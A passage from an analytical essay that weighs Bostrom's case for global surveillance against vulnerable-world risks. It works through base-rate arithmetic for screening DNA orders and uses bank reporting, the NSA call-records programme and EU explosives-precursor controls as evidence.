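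Ćirković objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. He argues that engineers do not arrive at technologies at random but build each one on others, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which and identify the catastrophic ones before anyone develops them. He compares this to a mechanic, who can repair a car without memorising every part because he knows how the groups of parts fit together. Bostrom allows for some foresight. He recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, and he thinks it obvious that nobody should work on bioweapons. But a good map of dangerous inventions would also be useful to attackers, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can spread hazardous information. A map might therefore have to remain secret, which would make it harder for other scientists to correct.

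A technology's danger also depends on the society around it, so a technique that would devastate one society might be manageable in another. Nielsen points out that fire is easier to live with where people have fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes.

### How many people would use it

Bostrom gives no data for his figure of one person in a million. He does have evidence that such people exist, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, in his view, would probably have used them. But many violent groups want something else, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. Fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and they may be worse at organising and recruiting.

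Lack of skill would not protect anyone in the type 1 world, because Bostrom defines the technology as easy enough for nearly any attacker to use. Today it still offers some protection. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only about one in twenty of the novices with AI finished the core tasks. If the same share of Bostrom's 8,000 people had the necessary skill, 400 would remain. Under the same tenfold-step assumption, the chance that there are enough attackers would fall from about 98% to 65%. A skill barrier is therefore worth keeping, but it would not remove the risk.

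### Whether milder measures would be enough

Bostrom considers secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and more careful risk assessment, and for each he finds a case in which it fails. Others can rediscover a secret, governments cannot control a material found in every kitchen, and the threat of prison does not deter someone who is willing to die. Critics answer that he has not shown surveillance to be the best remaining option, since vaccines, protective equipment or other defences might contain the damage.

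His defenders reply that a type 1 vulnerability is by definition one that such defences do not contain. This reply succeeds, but the more protections a technology must overcome to count as a black ball, the less likely anyone is to invent one. A supporter of the panopticon cannot use a broad definition to make the danger look probable and then a narrow one to dismiss alternatives to surveillance.

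### Whether surveillance would work

Even a perfect recording of everybody's life would prevent an attack only if someone recognised the preparations in time. Bostrom says this depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they differ from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. Biology is a hard case because harmful research looks much like ordinary research. A camera around a scientist's neck might record someone moving clear liquid between tubes, but the software would also have to identify the liquid.

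The system would also have to cover every country, or attackers would move to one that had refused. Bostrom accepts this, and argues that a state that refused surveillance because its constitution protects privacy would endanger others much as a failed state does when it shelters pirates. He acknowledges that powerful states might have to impose the system, and that legitimacy is not strictly necessary for it to work. Many people who might consent to a tag from their own elected government would refuse one that a foreign power had forced on their country.

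Surveillance could also create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so creeping surveillance could make the world more vulnerable. He names this possibility after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković cites scholars who link totalitarian rule to nihilism, but his central case is fictional and he does not estimate the size of the effect.

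The earlier formula gives some idea of how much the backlash might matter. If surveillance stops 99% of 10,000 attackers, 100 remain, and the chance that they are enough is 50%. If resentment doubles the number of attackers, 200 remain and the chance rises to about 58%. On these assumptions, the backlash would undo some of the benefit but not most of it, unless it also made attackers better at hiding or brought them into the surveillance service.

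### Tyranny as a catastrophe of its own

People can die in huge numbers because their government has too much power, and Nielsen cites the purges and the Gulag when discussing what surveillance has made possible. AI could make such a government much harder to remove. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how fear of AI-enabled terrorism could push governments into intense surveillance that entrenches a totalitarian regime, perhaps permanently. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that a stable regime of this kind would be an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. It also cites the scholar Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong courts and oversight bodies often fail to protect individual rights in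 their surveillance programmes. The book chapter *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a measure against catastrophe does more harm than good, and proposes making the judgement of such risks more democratic.

Bostrom has two replies. The first is that designers could require permission from several independent bodies before the system operates, and show each official only the facts needed for a decision. The second is that a system a government builds calmly may prevent a worse one that it would build in panic after the first attack. By that reasoning, a well-designed programme could even lower the overall risk of tyranny. Against this, he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but a later government that did not could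 still use the cameras.

Nielsen is more hopeful than most critics. He observes that Apple and Google hold far more information about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, held about the typical citizen, yet seem to have done much less harm with it. He wonders why, and suggests research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He thinks there are plenty of obvious improvements to try, because existing systems mostly operate with little outside oversight or competition. But his comparison is weakened by the fact that Apple cannot arrest anyone and works under governments that can punish it, while a worldwide surveillance authority would have nobody above it.

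### Where the conclusion flips

Nobody knows the relevant probabilities, but invented numbers show which ones matter most. Suppose the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true and, if it is true, the chance of a catastrophe this century is 50%. The overall risk is then 20% × 50% = 10%. On the earlier assumptions, a system that stops 99% of attackers halves this risk to 5%. Suppose also that the chance of a lasting tyranny is 2% without the system and 7% with it. The system then lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by five, so if the two outcomes are equally bad, its benefit and harm cancel out. It would be worth building if the risk of tyranny with it were 6%, but not if it were 8%.

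More generally, the system does more good than harm if

v × 50% × e > k × T

where v is the probability that the hypothesis is true, e is the share of the catastrophic risk that surveillance removes, T is the added risk of tyranny, and k is how bad tyranny is compared with the catastrophe. The table shows how large v must be for the two sides to balance when k is 1.

| Attackers stopped | Risk removed (e) | Break-even v if T is 5 points | Break-even v if T is 10 points |
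|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | None | None |
| 90% | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| 99% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 75% | 13% | 27% |

A surveillance system that stops half of all attackers is not worth building even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is certainly true. Raising the share of attackers stopped from 90% to 99% halves how confident the system's supporters need to be in the hypothesis. The argument therefore depends as much on how well the police perform as on the dangers of future technology.

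The last column also applies if the added risk stays at five points but tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe. That could well be so, because humanity could recover from the death of 15% of its members but not from a permanent tyranny. But the worst black balls would kill everyone, which would be at least as bad as tyranny. Bostrom's point about timing also strengthens the case for surveillance. If building the system calmly prevents a harsher one later, T might be only two points, and a 99% effective system would break even when v is 8%. The formula leaves out the benefit of less ordinary crime and the everyday harm to free thought, which everyone would suffer even if no tyrant came to power.

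### What follows for checks on a few goods

Bostrom's argument for the panopticon does not directly support checks on DNA orders or chemical sales, which are a much weaker proposal than watching everyone. He needs universal surveillance because he assumes that the attacker's materials are everywhere, whereas these checks work because the attacker must buy something scarce. A person can therefore reject the vulnerable world hypothesis and still favour DNA screening, since preventing one epidemic would be reason enough. The objection that the panopticon is tyrannical is also not by itself a reason to reject screening, because a supplier that compares orders with a list adds very little to a would-be dictator's power.

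Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as better tracking of important biological materials and equipment, stricter know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers, and background checks for staff in certain laboratories. He would also prefer that a few closely monitored firms make DNA for everyone, rather than letting people buy their own synthesis machines. He warns that these measures protect against only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a time. For instance, checks on orders to DNA firms would catch much less once every laboratory had its own machine.

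At that point, supporters of the checks would have to let them lapse or extend them to the machines, their users and perhaps what happens in the laboratory. Bostrom thinks society might reach something close to full surveillance through gradual, convenient steps. But limited checks could also make that outcome less likely by preventing an attack, after which panicked voters might accept almost any measure. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the law limits in advance what the checks may cover.

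Bostrom mentions in passing that frightened governments might lock people up whenever unreliable indicators put the chance that they will try to destroy a city above 1%. In a milder version, governments would only stop these people from buying the equipment and materials for an attack, much as a supplier refuses customers on a secret list. If each person's chance were exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 people blocked would never have attempted an attack.

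## False alarms when offenders are rare

Probably far fewer than 1% of a DNA firm's customers are planning an attack. When the base rate, the share of real offenders among everyone checked, is that low, even a very accurate check mostly flags innocent people.

### Ten malicious orders in ten million

Suppose DNA firms receive 10 million orders a year, and 10 of them are malicious. Software catches 99% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will probably catch all ten attackers, but it will also flag 1% of 9,999,990 harmless orders, which is about 100,000. For every attacker, the staff who review the flags will meet about 10,000 customers who have done nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, and real DNA screens have other error rates, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare:

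share of flags that are real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of malicious orders that the screen catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With b at one in a million, raising d from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference to the share of flags that are real, but lowering f makes a large difference. If the software wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless orders, false alarms fall to about 1,000, and about one flag in 100 is real. For half of the flags to be real, f would have to be about as small as b.

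Adding a second check can be an easier way to reduce false alarms than perfecting the first. Suppose staff then contact the customer's institution, and this check also catches 99% of attackers and wrongly suspects 1% of honest customers.

| Screen | Malicious orders caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% | 9.9 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wrongly flags 1%, then a second check | 9.8 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
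| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01%, then a second check | 9.8 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The table assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an honest customer who fails the first is no more likely than anyone else to fail the second. Real checks often overlap. A vaccine laboratory may fail the first check because it orders pieces of a dangerous virus, and the second because it works on dangerous viruses. If 30% of the 1,000 wrongly flagged customers also fail the second check, 300 false alarms remain, and only about one flag in 32 is real. Attackers can also prepare for a check. Someone with a stolen university login might pass the second, and staff would then release an order that the software had rightly stopped.

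False alarms also repeatedly affect the same people. A laboratory that places 200 orders a year has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if the false alarm rate is 1%, and a 2% chance if it is 0.01%. Nobody knows how many malicious orders there are. If there is only one every ten years, the better software produces about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

### When a low hit rate is acceptable

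Supporters of screening can accept all of this and still defend it. Airport security finds very few bombs among the bags it searches, and most passengers put up with the delay. If a flag costs a customer a phone call and the attack would have killed thousands, 10,000 phone calls may be a reasonable price. A screen does more good than harm if

M × d × s × H > F × C + N × k

On the left, M is the number of malicious orders a year, d is again the share the screen catches, s is the chance that catching one prevents an attack that would otherwise have happened, and H is the harm of that attack. On the right, F is the number of false alarms, C is the average cost of each, N is the number of orders, and k is the cost of checking one.

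For example, suppose one malicious order is placed every ten years, catching it prevents an attack one time in ten, and checking each of 10 million orders costs $1. The table shows how much harm an attack would have to do for the screening to break even.

| False-alarm rate | A false alarm costs $500 | A false alarm costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 billion | $506 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $6 billion |

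A serious epidemic could easily do more than $6 billion of damage, so three of these four screens would be worth having even though nearly every flag is false. The fourth would be worth having only if it prevented a catastrophe. Designers can improve a screen as much by cutting the cost of each false alarm a hundredfold as by cutting the number of false alarms a hundredfold.

A false alarm does little harm if the firm asks a question, the customer answers it within a day, and nobody outside the firm learns of it. It becomes harmful if the firm cancels the order, tells the police, keeps a record that makes the next flag more likely, or won't say what the problem was. The same flag is less of a burden for a scientist with a permanent post and a legal department than for a biologist at a community laboratory. False alarms can also make reviewers less careful, since someone who has just cleared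 9,999 harmless orders may clear the next one without reading it.

If H is large enough, the formula can also justify almost any C, including the freedom tags in Bostrom's panopticon. The factor s limits this, because it should count only attacks that a less burdensome measure would not have stopped. Estimating s is difficult for DNA orders because there is hardly any record of attacks. Banks have checked customers for the authorities for decades, so they provide better evidence of how such a system works in practice.

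### What banks have to do

US banks must comply with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments, which have survived several court challenges. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers these rules. A bank must first verify who its customers are when they open an account, and then keep its understanding of them up to date, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

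The bank then monitors customers' transactions with software that raises alerts when they match patterns that may indicate crime. Staff dismiss most alerts and turn others into cases. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, an investigator may review the bank's records and ask the customer questions before deciding whether to report.

Banks must report to the government every cash transaction above $10,000 in a day, whether or not it looks suspicious. They must also report transactions of $5,000 or more that suggest money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. The cash limit has not changed since 1972. GAO calculates that if the limit had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year since 2014. Inflation has therefore extended the monitoring to transactions worth much less in real terms, without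 any vote in Congress.

Finally, the law forbids the bank to tell customers that it has reported them. The ban has a good reason, since a money launderer who learned of the report would move the money or flee, but it also keeps honest customers from correcting mistakes. In the formula, secrecy raises both s and C.

### How many reports investigators use

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions in fiscal 2025.

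Investigators open few of the cash reports. Of the 167 million that banks filed from 2014 to 2023, police and other law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal by the end of 2023. Some agencies also copy the data into their own systems. When GAO included those systems, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. These counts can overstate or understate use, because an investigator can open a report without reading it, or read a summary on the search screen without opening the report.

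The best-known figure on suspicion reports comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group for banks. According to the study, about 4% of the more than 640,000 suspicion reports that banks filed in 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how often the reports are used, because the group's members want lighter rules and a bank may never learn that a detective has read its report.

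In a GAO survey of all 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, about 91% called the cash reports important to their work. FinCEN reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people with ties to bank reports in fiscal 2025 and 2,795 such people were convicted. In 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, a bank had filed a report on the main suspect. The IRS also takes part in teams in 94 court districts that meet regularly to read reports and hand out leads.

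The figures from the banks and the investigators are compatible because they have different denominators. The IRS figure is the share of suspects who have a report, and the Bank Policy Institute's figure is the share of reports that lead to a suspect. The first can be high while the second is tiny, as with the ten malicious orders. FinCEN's data on terrorism include both kinds of figure. About 15% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations had a link to a bank report in 2025, but only 636 suspicion reports named a subject of those investigations, about one in every 7,500 that the government received. The others are not all false alarms, since most concerned fraud or other crimes and could have been useful to someone else. But a suspicion report about a bank customer is very weak evidence of terrorism.

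Only 11.7% of the IRS's new investigations began with a bank report. The rest began with some other suspicion, and investigators who then searched the database mostly found a report already there. So the system is better at supporting investigations than at starting them. A DNA seller needs a system that can raise the first suspicion, because it has to stop the order before the attack. Storing reports for later searches also intrudes more on privacy, since the database is useful only if it holds records of many people whom nobody yet suspects. Agencies searched the bank reports almost 64 million times in fiscal 2025.

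The amount of crime the system prevents is harder to estimate. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that no one collects complete government-wide data on the results of money-laundering investigations. The Justice Department was building a shared database until 2025, when it closed the office responsible. In FinCEN's 2025 annual survey of people who use its products, 91% of respondents found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But GAO found that only 2% to 10% of users responded between 2018 and 2022, and those who like a service may be more likely to reply.

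European evidence is no more conclusive. In the EU, banks send their suspicions to a national Financial Intelligence Unit, which analyses them and can refuse police requests it considers disproportionate. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Directive (EU) 2019/1153* (2026) concludes that access to financial data has improved, but that the authorities still lack the capacity to process large amounts of it. In its *Report on the evaluation of Directive (EU) 2018/1673 on combating money laundering* (2026), which covers the EU's criminal law on laundering, the Commission could not fully compare the law's costs with the resulting prosecutions and confiscations because data were missing.

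### What the system costs banks and customers

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and about $21 million complying with anti-money-laundering rules in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, 29% of the money went to checking identities and 28% to reporting. Eleven banks are too few to estimate a national total.

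Estimates of the work behind each suspicion report differ by about a factor of ten. FinCEN put it at 1.98 hours. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed banks, divided the yearly hours of all staff who handle suspicion reports by the number of reports, and got 21.41 hours. The second figure better measures the work a screening system creates because it includes time spent on alerts that lead to no report. If it held for all 4.8 million reports a year, the work would take about 103 million hours, equivalent to some 50,000 full-time employees. The true total may be lower, because many reports come from money-transfer firms and casinos, which may spend less time on each one.

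Customers are harmed in other ways, and the worst is probably losing an account. FinCEN's annual review includes the number of reports, searches and convictions, but not the number of closed accounts. GAO found that some of the 11 banks had limited their higher-risk business to save on compliance costs. This can make sense even if the bank thinks the customer is honest, because a shopkeeper who deposits a lot of cash and earns the bank a few hundred dollars a year is not worth keeping if each report takes 21 hours.

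Many US states allow the sale of cannabis but federal law does not, so banks routinely file suspicion reports on cannabis businesses. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), in about 80% of these reports the bank notes only that the customer sells cannabis, without any sign of further wrongdoing, and in about 13% it records that it has ended the relationship. Ordinary customers probably lose their accounts much less often, because few of them work in a trade that federal law prohibits. But when a false alarm does lead a bank to close an account, it can leave a family business unable to pay its staff, and the ban on disclosure prevents the bank from telling the customer about any report behind the decision.

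### Why banks report too much

A bank that fails to report a criminal may face a large fine. If it reports an innocent customer, it pays for some paperwork, and the law protects it if the customer sues. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025 on TD Bank, the cash-transport company Brink's and a casino. Smaller reprimands are common. Between 2015 and 2018, regulators found violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised each year.

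Suppose filing a report costs the bank $1,000, and failing to file one costs $1 million if the regulator finds out. The bank saves money by filing whenever the chance of being caught and fined is above one in 1,000, so filing makes financial sense even when an employee is 99.8% sure that silence would be safe. The bank ignores the harm to the customer because it does not pay for that harm and the customer does not know whom to complain to. Employees have the same incentive to file, since nobody loses a job over an unnecessary report.

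False alarms are bad for investigators as well. Many banks filed a suspicion report whenever a customer's cash transactions added up to more than $10,000 in a day, even if the customer was a restaurant with an obvious reason to handle cash. According to PYMNTS, Treasury officials have admitted that banks felt they had to report every borderline case, which had "flooded the system with noise". FinCEN has now told banks that they need not report such customers without evidence that they deliberately split transactions to stay under the limit. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants more thorough reform. In a comment on a 2026 proposal to change the rules for banks' monitoring programmes, he complains that the system rewards paperwork rather than success against crime.

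Software could make the problem worse. Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance products, expects AI agents to produce a surge in reports. If AI cuts the cost of a report from $1,000 to $10, the bank in the example should file whenever the risk of a fine is above one in 100,000. Better AI could also improve the reports by checking innocent explanations before a person sees the alert, but banks have little reason to pay for that while regulators punish them only for failing to report.

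A DNA firm or chemical supplier would face the same incentive under a law that punished it only for missing dangerous orders. The incentive might even be stronger, since the firm would also fear for its reputation if its product were used to cause an epidemic. Lawmakers could reduce the pressure by protecting firms that followed a published procedure, even if they missed an attacker, or by checking a sample of each firm's refusals and reports for needless ones. Both measures would probably let through a few more dangerous orders than a system in which firms report everything and somebody reads every report.

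### Starting from a suspect

Investigators can avoid much of the base-rate problem by starting with someone they already have reason to suspect. Under a separate US procedure, if credible evidence connects a person to terrorism or money laundering, agencies can ask banks through FinCEN whether that person has accounts with them. In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people or firms, and the banks found 64,259 matches. The banks do not have to judge whether anyone looks suspicious. However, this method cannot find attackers nobody has heard of, and finding them is the main reason for wanting to screen everybody.

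The NSA tried to combine the two approaches. Besides PRISM, Snowden's leaks revealed that it was collecting nearly all the call records of certain US telephone companies. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, explains how this worked in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

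The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was connected to terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had called 100 others with no overlap, a single search would reach 1,010,100 numbers. Real contacts overlap a great deal, but even 1% of that total would be more than 10,000 numbers.

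After the leaks, the intelligence agencies listed 54 successes against terrorism, 12 of which had involved the telephone records. The board, which had access to classified material, examined those 12 and sorted them by what the records had contributed. Some cases fell into more than one group.

| Contribution of the telephone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
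| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Found that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The one new suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In nearly every case where the programme added details, the FBI already had the same information from other sources. The board found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It saw no evidence of deliberate abuse but thought a record of everyone's calls could discourage people from contacting journalists or campaign groups. It concluded that the law did not authorise the programme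 and recommended ending it.

Defenders of the programme argued that the NSA could search its own database almost instantly, whereas separate requests to each company might take days. The database went back five years, while companies had to keep records for only eighteen months. The NSA could also find a link between two suspects through a third person whose calls alone would not have justified a request. They also argued that a search that found nothing was useful if it let the FBI move its agents to a more urgent case. The board accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that a tool can be valuable without stopping an attack by itself, but it had seen no case in which these advantages produced a result that investigators could not have got otherwise.

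Rachel Brand, one of the board's five members, voted for several immediate limits on the programme but dissented from the recommendation to shut it down without an adequate replacement. She thought her colleagues gave too little weight to preventing attacks. She also warned that the public would blame the agencies after the next large attack, as it had after 11 September 2001, and that policy would swing back again.

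The rarity of attacks helps the programme's defenders. The board looked at about seven years of results, and by the statistical rule that applied to Bostrom's urn, seven years without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to 3/7, or one every two to three years. A programme that stopped attacks that often might well be justified, and the record could not rule out that rate. But the board also found that where the records had helped, ordinary requests aimed at particular suspects would usually have worked as well. This means that s in the formula was close to zero, so a larger H does little to justify the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the agency request records from the companies instead.

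## Controls on the chemicals used to make explosives and drugs

Unlike a telephone company, a shop that sells chemicals can stop an attack by refusing a sale. Governments have relied on such refusals for decades to prevent homemade bombs and illegal drugs, so these controls are probably the closest precedent for checks on DNA orders and laboratory equipment. Here too, most buyers are harmless. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) lists disinfectants, shampoos, carpet cleaners and nail polish removers among the products that can contain low concentrations of explosives precursors.

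### What EU law requires of sellers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, lists nine restricted substances and nine reportable ones. The public may not buy restricted substances, such as nitric acid and hydrogen peroxide, above a set strength. Anyone may buy reportable substances, such as acetone, at any strength, but sellers must report suspicious purchases from either list to the authorities.

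Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide, for example, at concentrations of up to 12%. Between 12% and 35%, a private person needs a licence, which only some countries issue. Above 35%, no private person may have it. The law allows no licences for five of the nine restricted substances, in four cases because lawmakers saw no legitimate household use for a strong version. The ban covers possession and use as well as sale, so people who already owned a strong solution had one year to use it up or get rid of it.

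Businesses don't need a licence, but the seller has to check that the customer is a business. The seller must ask for proof of identity, the customer's trade, the company's name, address and tax number, and the intended use, and judge whether that use fits the trade. For example, a fertiliser dealer might accept a farmer's explanation but question the same one from a hairdresser. The seller need not repeat the questions within a year unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

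The seller keeps this information for 18 months, and inspectors or the police can ask to see it. The regulation does not require them to name a suspect first, although national law may add conditions. It also does not create a central register of purchases, so an official who wanted to know everything one firm had bought would have to ask each of its suppliers.

Sellers must report a purchase within 24 hours of deciding that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the buyer wants to make explosives. They may also refuse the sale. The warning signs in the regulation include a customer who seems unfamiliar with the product's use or is unwilling to show proof of identity. These signs also fit an honest beginner, someone who speaks the local language badly, or a person who dislikes handing over a passport.

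The rules are less strict than those for banks in two ways. The regulation doesn't ban telling customers about a report. It also protects online marketplaces that miss a suspicious sale despite reasonable procedures, which reduces the pressure to report everyone. But it lets each country set the penalties for other failings, and a shop that fears a fine still has more reason to report than to stay silent.

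The lawmakers acknowledged in the preamble that the checks interfere with the rights to private life and data protection. They rely mainly on the EU's general data protection law for safeguards, which limits how much information organisations may collect, what they may use it for and how long they may keep it. The 18-month limit applies to the seller's records, but the regulation sets no deadline for the police to delete a suspicion report, which is more damaging because it links a named person with bomb-making.

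### A ban in France and licences in Sweden

Governments can either ban public access to these chemicals completely or license it. Based on the national measures in the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), at least 16 of the 27 EU member states have a ban, including France, and at least eight issue licences. Sweden licenses four substances, the most EU law allows.

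In France, the retired teacher who wants strong acid for etching metal has to use weaker acid or give up the technique, but the authorities don't learn about her hobby. In Sweden, she can apply for a licence if she shows that she needs the acid. The authority must consider whether a weaker solution would do, how she will store the acid, and whether she has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. A licence lasts at most three years. At each purchase, the shop checks the licence and her identity, writes the amount on the licence and keeps a record. She can appeal a refusal, unlike a bank customer who is the subject of a secret report.

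A professional printmaker could buy the same acid in either country after declaring her trade and what she would use the acid for. But the European Commission found that attackers had bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professionals, so a buyer's declared trade is a less reliable guide to risk than it seems.

Very few people have applied for licences. Under the EU's earlier regulation, which applied from September 2014, fewer than 1,000 people had applied across all the licensing countries by early 2018, and fewer than 500 had received a licence. The success rate ranged from 1% to 86% depending on the country. Some authorities granted licences by default, while others refused them by default. Applications also fell after the first year, which the Commission took to mean that hobbyists had switched to other products. Some probably had, since authorities often refused licences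 because a weaker solution would do. Others may have given up their hobbies, because the Commission also thought that the cost and trouble of a licence could deter people from applying. Its data cannot separate the two groups, since nobody records how many people give up a hobby.

### Evidence that the controls work

The most detailed evidence concerns the earlier regulation, which the EU replaced because attacks had continued. The 2019 regulation gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to evaluate its rules. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that follows the revision, the Commission announced the plan in July 2024. It consulted the public from March to June 2025. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, when the evaluation was due, the Commission still described the review as under way.

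The 2018 assessment has evidence on both sides. Twelve national authorities, 70% of those that reported, noticed a clear fall in the supply of precursors to the public. Some shops stopped selling restricted products even where the law allowed licensed sales. One country recorded a third fewer police cases involving precursors each year. Suspicion reports increased, and in 2015 a report from shop staff about a purchase helped German police prevent an attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. The buyer had apparently given a false name.

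But terrorists continued to make bombs from regulated chemicals, and used them in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. Investigators often discovered afterwards that the attackers had bought the ingredients under their real names. Six countries let the public buy some restricted substances if the shop registered the sale, but most of them had no system for checking the registers. People who plan to die in an attack also have little reason to hide their identity. The Frankfurt shop helped because its staff noticed something odd about the purchase, even though the buyer gave a false name. The registers did not help, because nobody read them in time. The 2019 regulation abolished registration of sales to the public, a measure that had collected many names but stopped few attackers.

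Many sellers did not know that the rules applied to them. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2017), a summary of the Commission's first report on the old law, notes that the authorities had difficulty informing all the sellers because there were so many. In one country, market researchers found many retailers who did not know they sold precursors. Reporting also varied widely. One country of five million people had collected only about 150 reports of suspicious sales, thefts and disappearances in several years, mostly from the police and other public bodies rather than shops.

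These facts cannot show whether the law prevented attacks. If Europe would normally suffer eight attacks with homemade explosives in four years, and a law prevented a quarter of them, the expected number would be six. But when the average is eight, chance alone usually produces anything from three to 14, so a count of six would not show that the law worked. Attackers also brought bomb-making skills back from war zones after 2014, while the law was in force, and the attacks might have been worse without the controls. The same rules applied across the EU, which left no similar group of countries without them for comparison. More suspicion reports could mean more plots or better-trained shop staff. The Commission also withheld details of incidents to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders cannot recheck its conclusions.

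Costs are only slightly easier to estimate. The Commission's best estimate was that firms spent €17.3 million a year training staff, and national authorities put the cost of one recent attack at more than €100 million. Preventing one such attack every six years would pay for the training. But the Commission expected simpler rules to save firms about 10% of their compliance costs, or €25 million to €75 million, which implies total compliance costs of €250 million to €750 million. If those are yearly sums, the law would have to prevent at least two or three attacks of that size every year to pay for itself, and no evidence suggests that it did.

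### How officials chose between the options

Before proposing the 2019 regulation, the Commission compared three options with leaving the law alone. It could offer only guidance and training, tighten the existing rules, or ban restricted substances for the public altogether. The complete ban would also have covered a longer list of chemicals and given the authorities real-time records of sales to businesses. The Commission gave each option 15 scores between −3 and +3 and added them up.

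| Option | Effectiveness | Costs and burdens | Fundamental rights | Fit with other laws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and training | +5.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +8.5 |
| Tighter rules | +11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +11 |
| Full ban and real-time records | +10 | −9.5 | −3 | −0.5 | −3 |

The Commission rejected the real-time records partly because their benefits would not justify the intrusion on personal data. But only one of the 15 scores covered privacy, while five covered costs. The full ban would have lost even if the Commission had ignored fundamental rights, mainly because it was expensive for firms and officials. If software made the records much less expensive to send and read, the same method would protect privacy much less. The final regulation does require records of sales to businesses, but the sellers keep them.

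In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for advice on the same question. In *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018), a committee reviewed 28 precursors and compared voluntary measures with a ban on sales to private buyers, a licensing system and a register of purchases. The committee thought governments should consider several chemicals together, since attackers can replace one with another, and should pay more attention to shops and online sales. It found too little evidence to recommend any of the three compulsory systems, so it asked the department for a more rigorous analysis of their costs and benefits. It also called for more federal support for voluntary measures, such as training shop staff to recognise suspicious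 purchases.

### The lapse of the US chemical facility programme

From 2007 to 2023, the United States had a different kind of control that applied to places storing dangerous chemicals rather than to shoppers. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), about 3,200 high-risk sites had to have security plans and admit federal inspectors. They also submitted the names of employees and visitors who could enter sensitive areas unescorted, which the government checked against its list of known and suspected terrorists.

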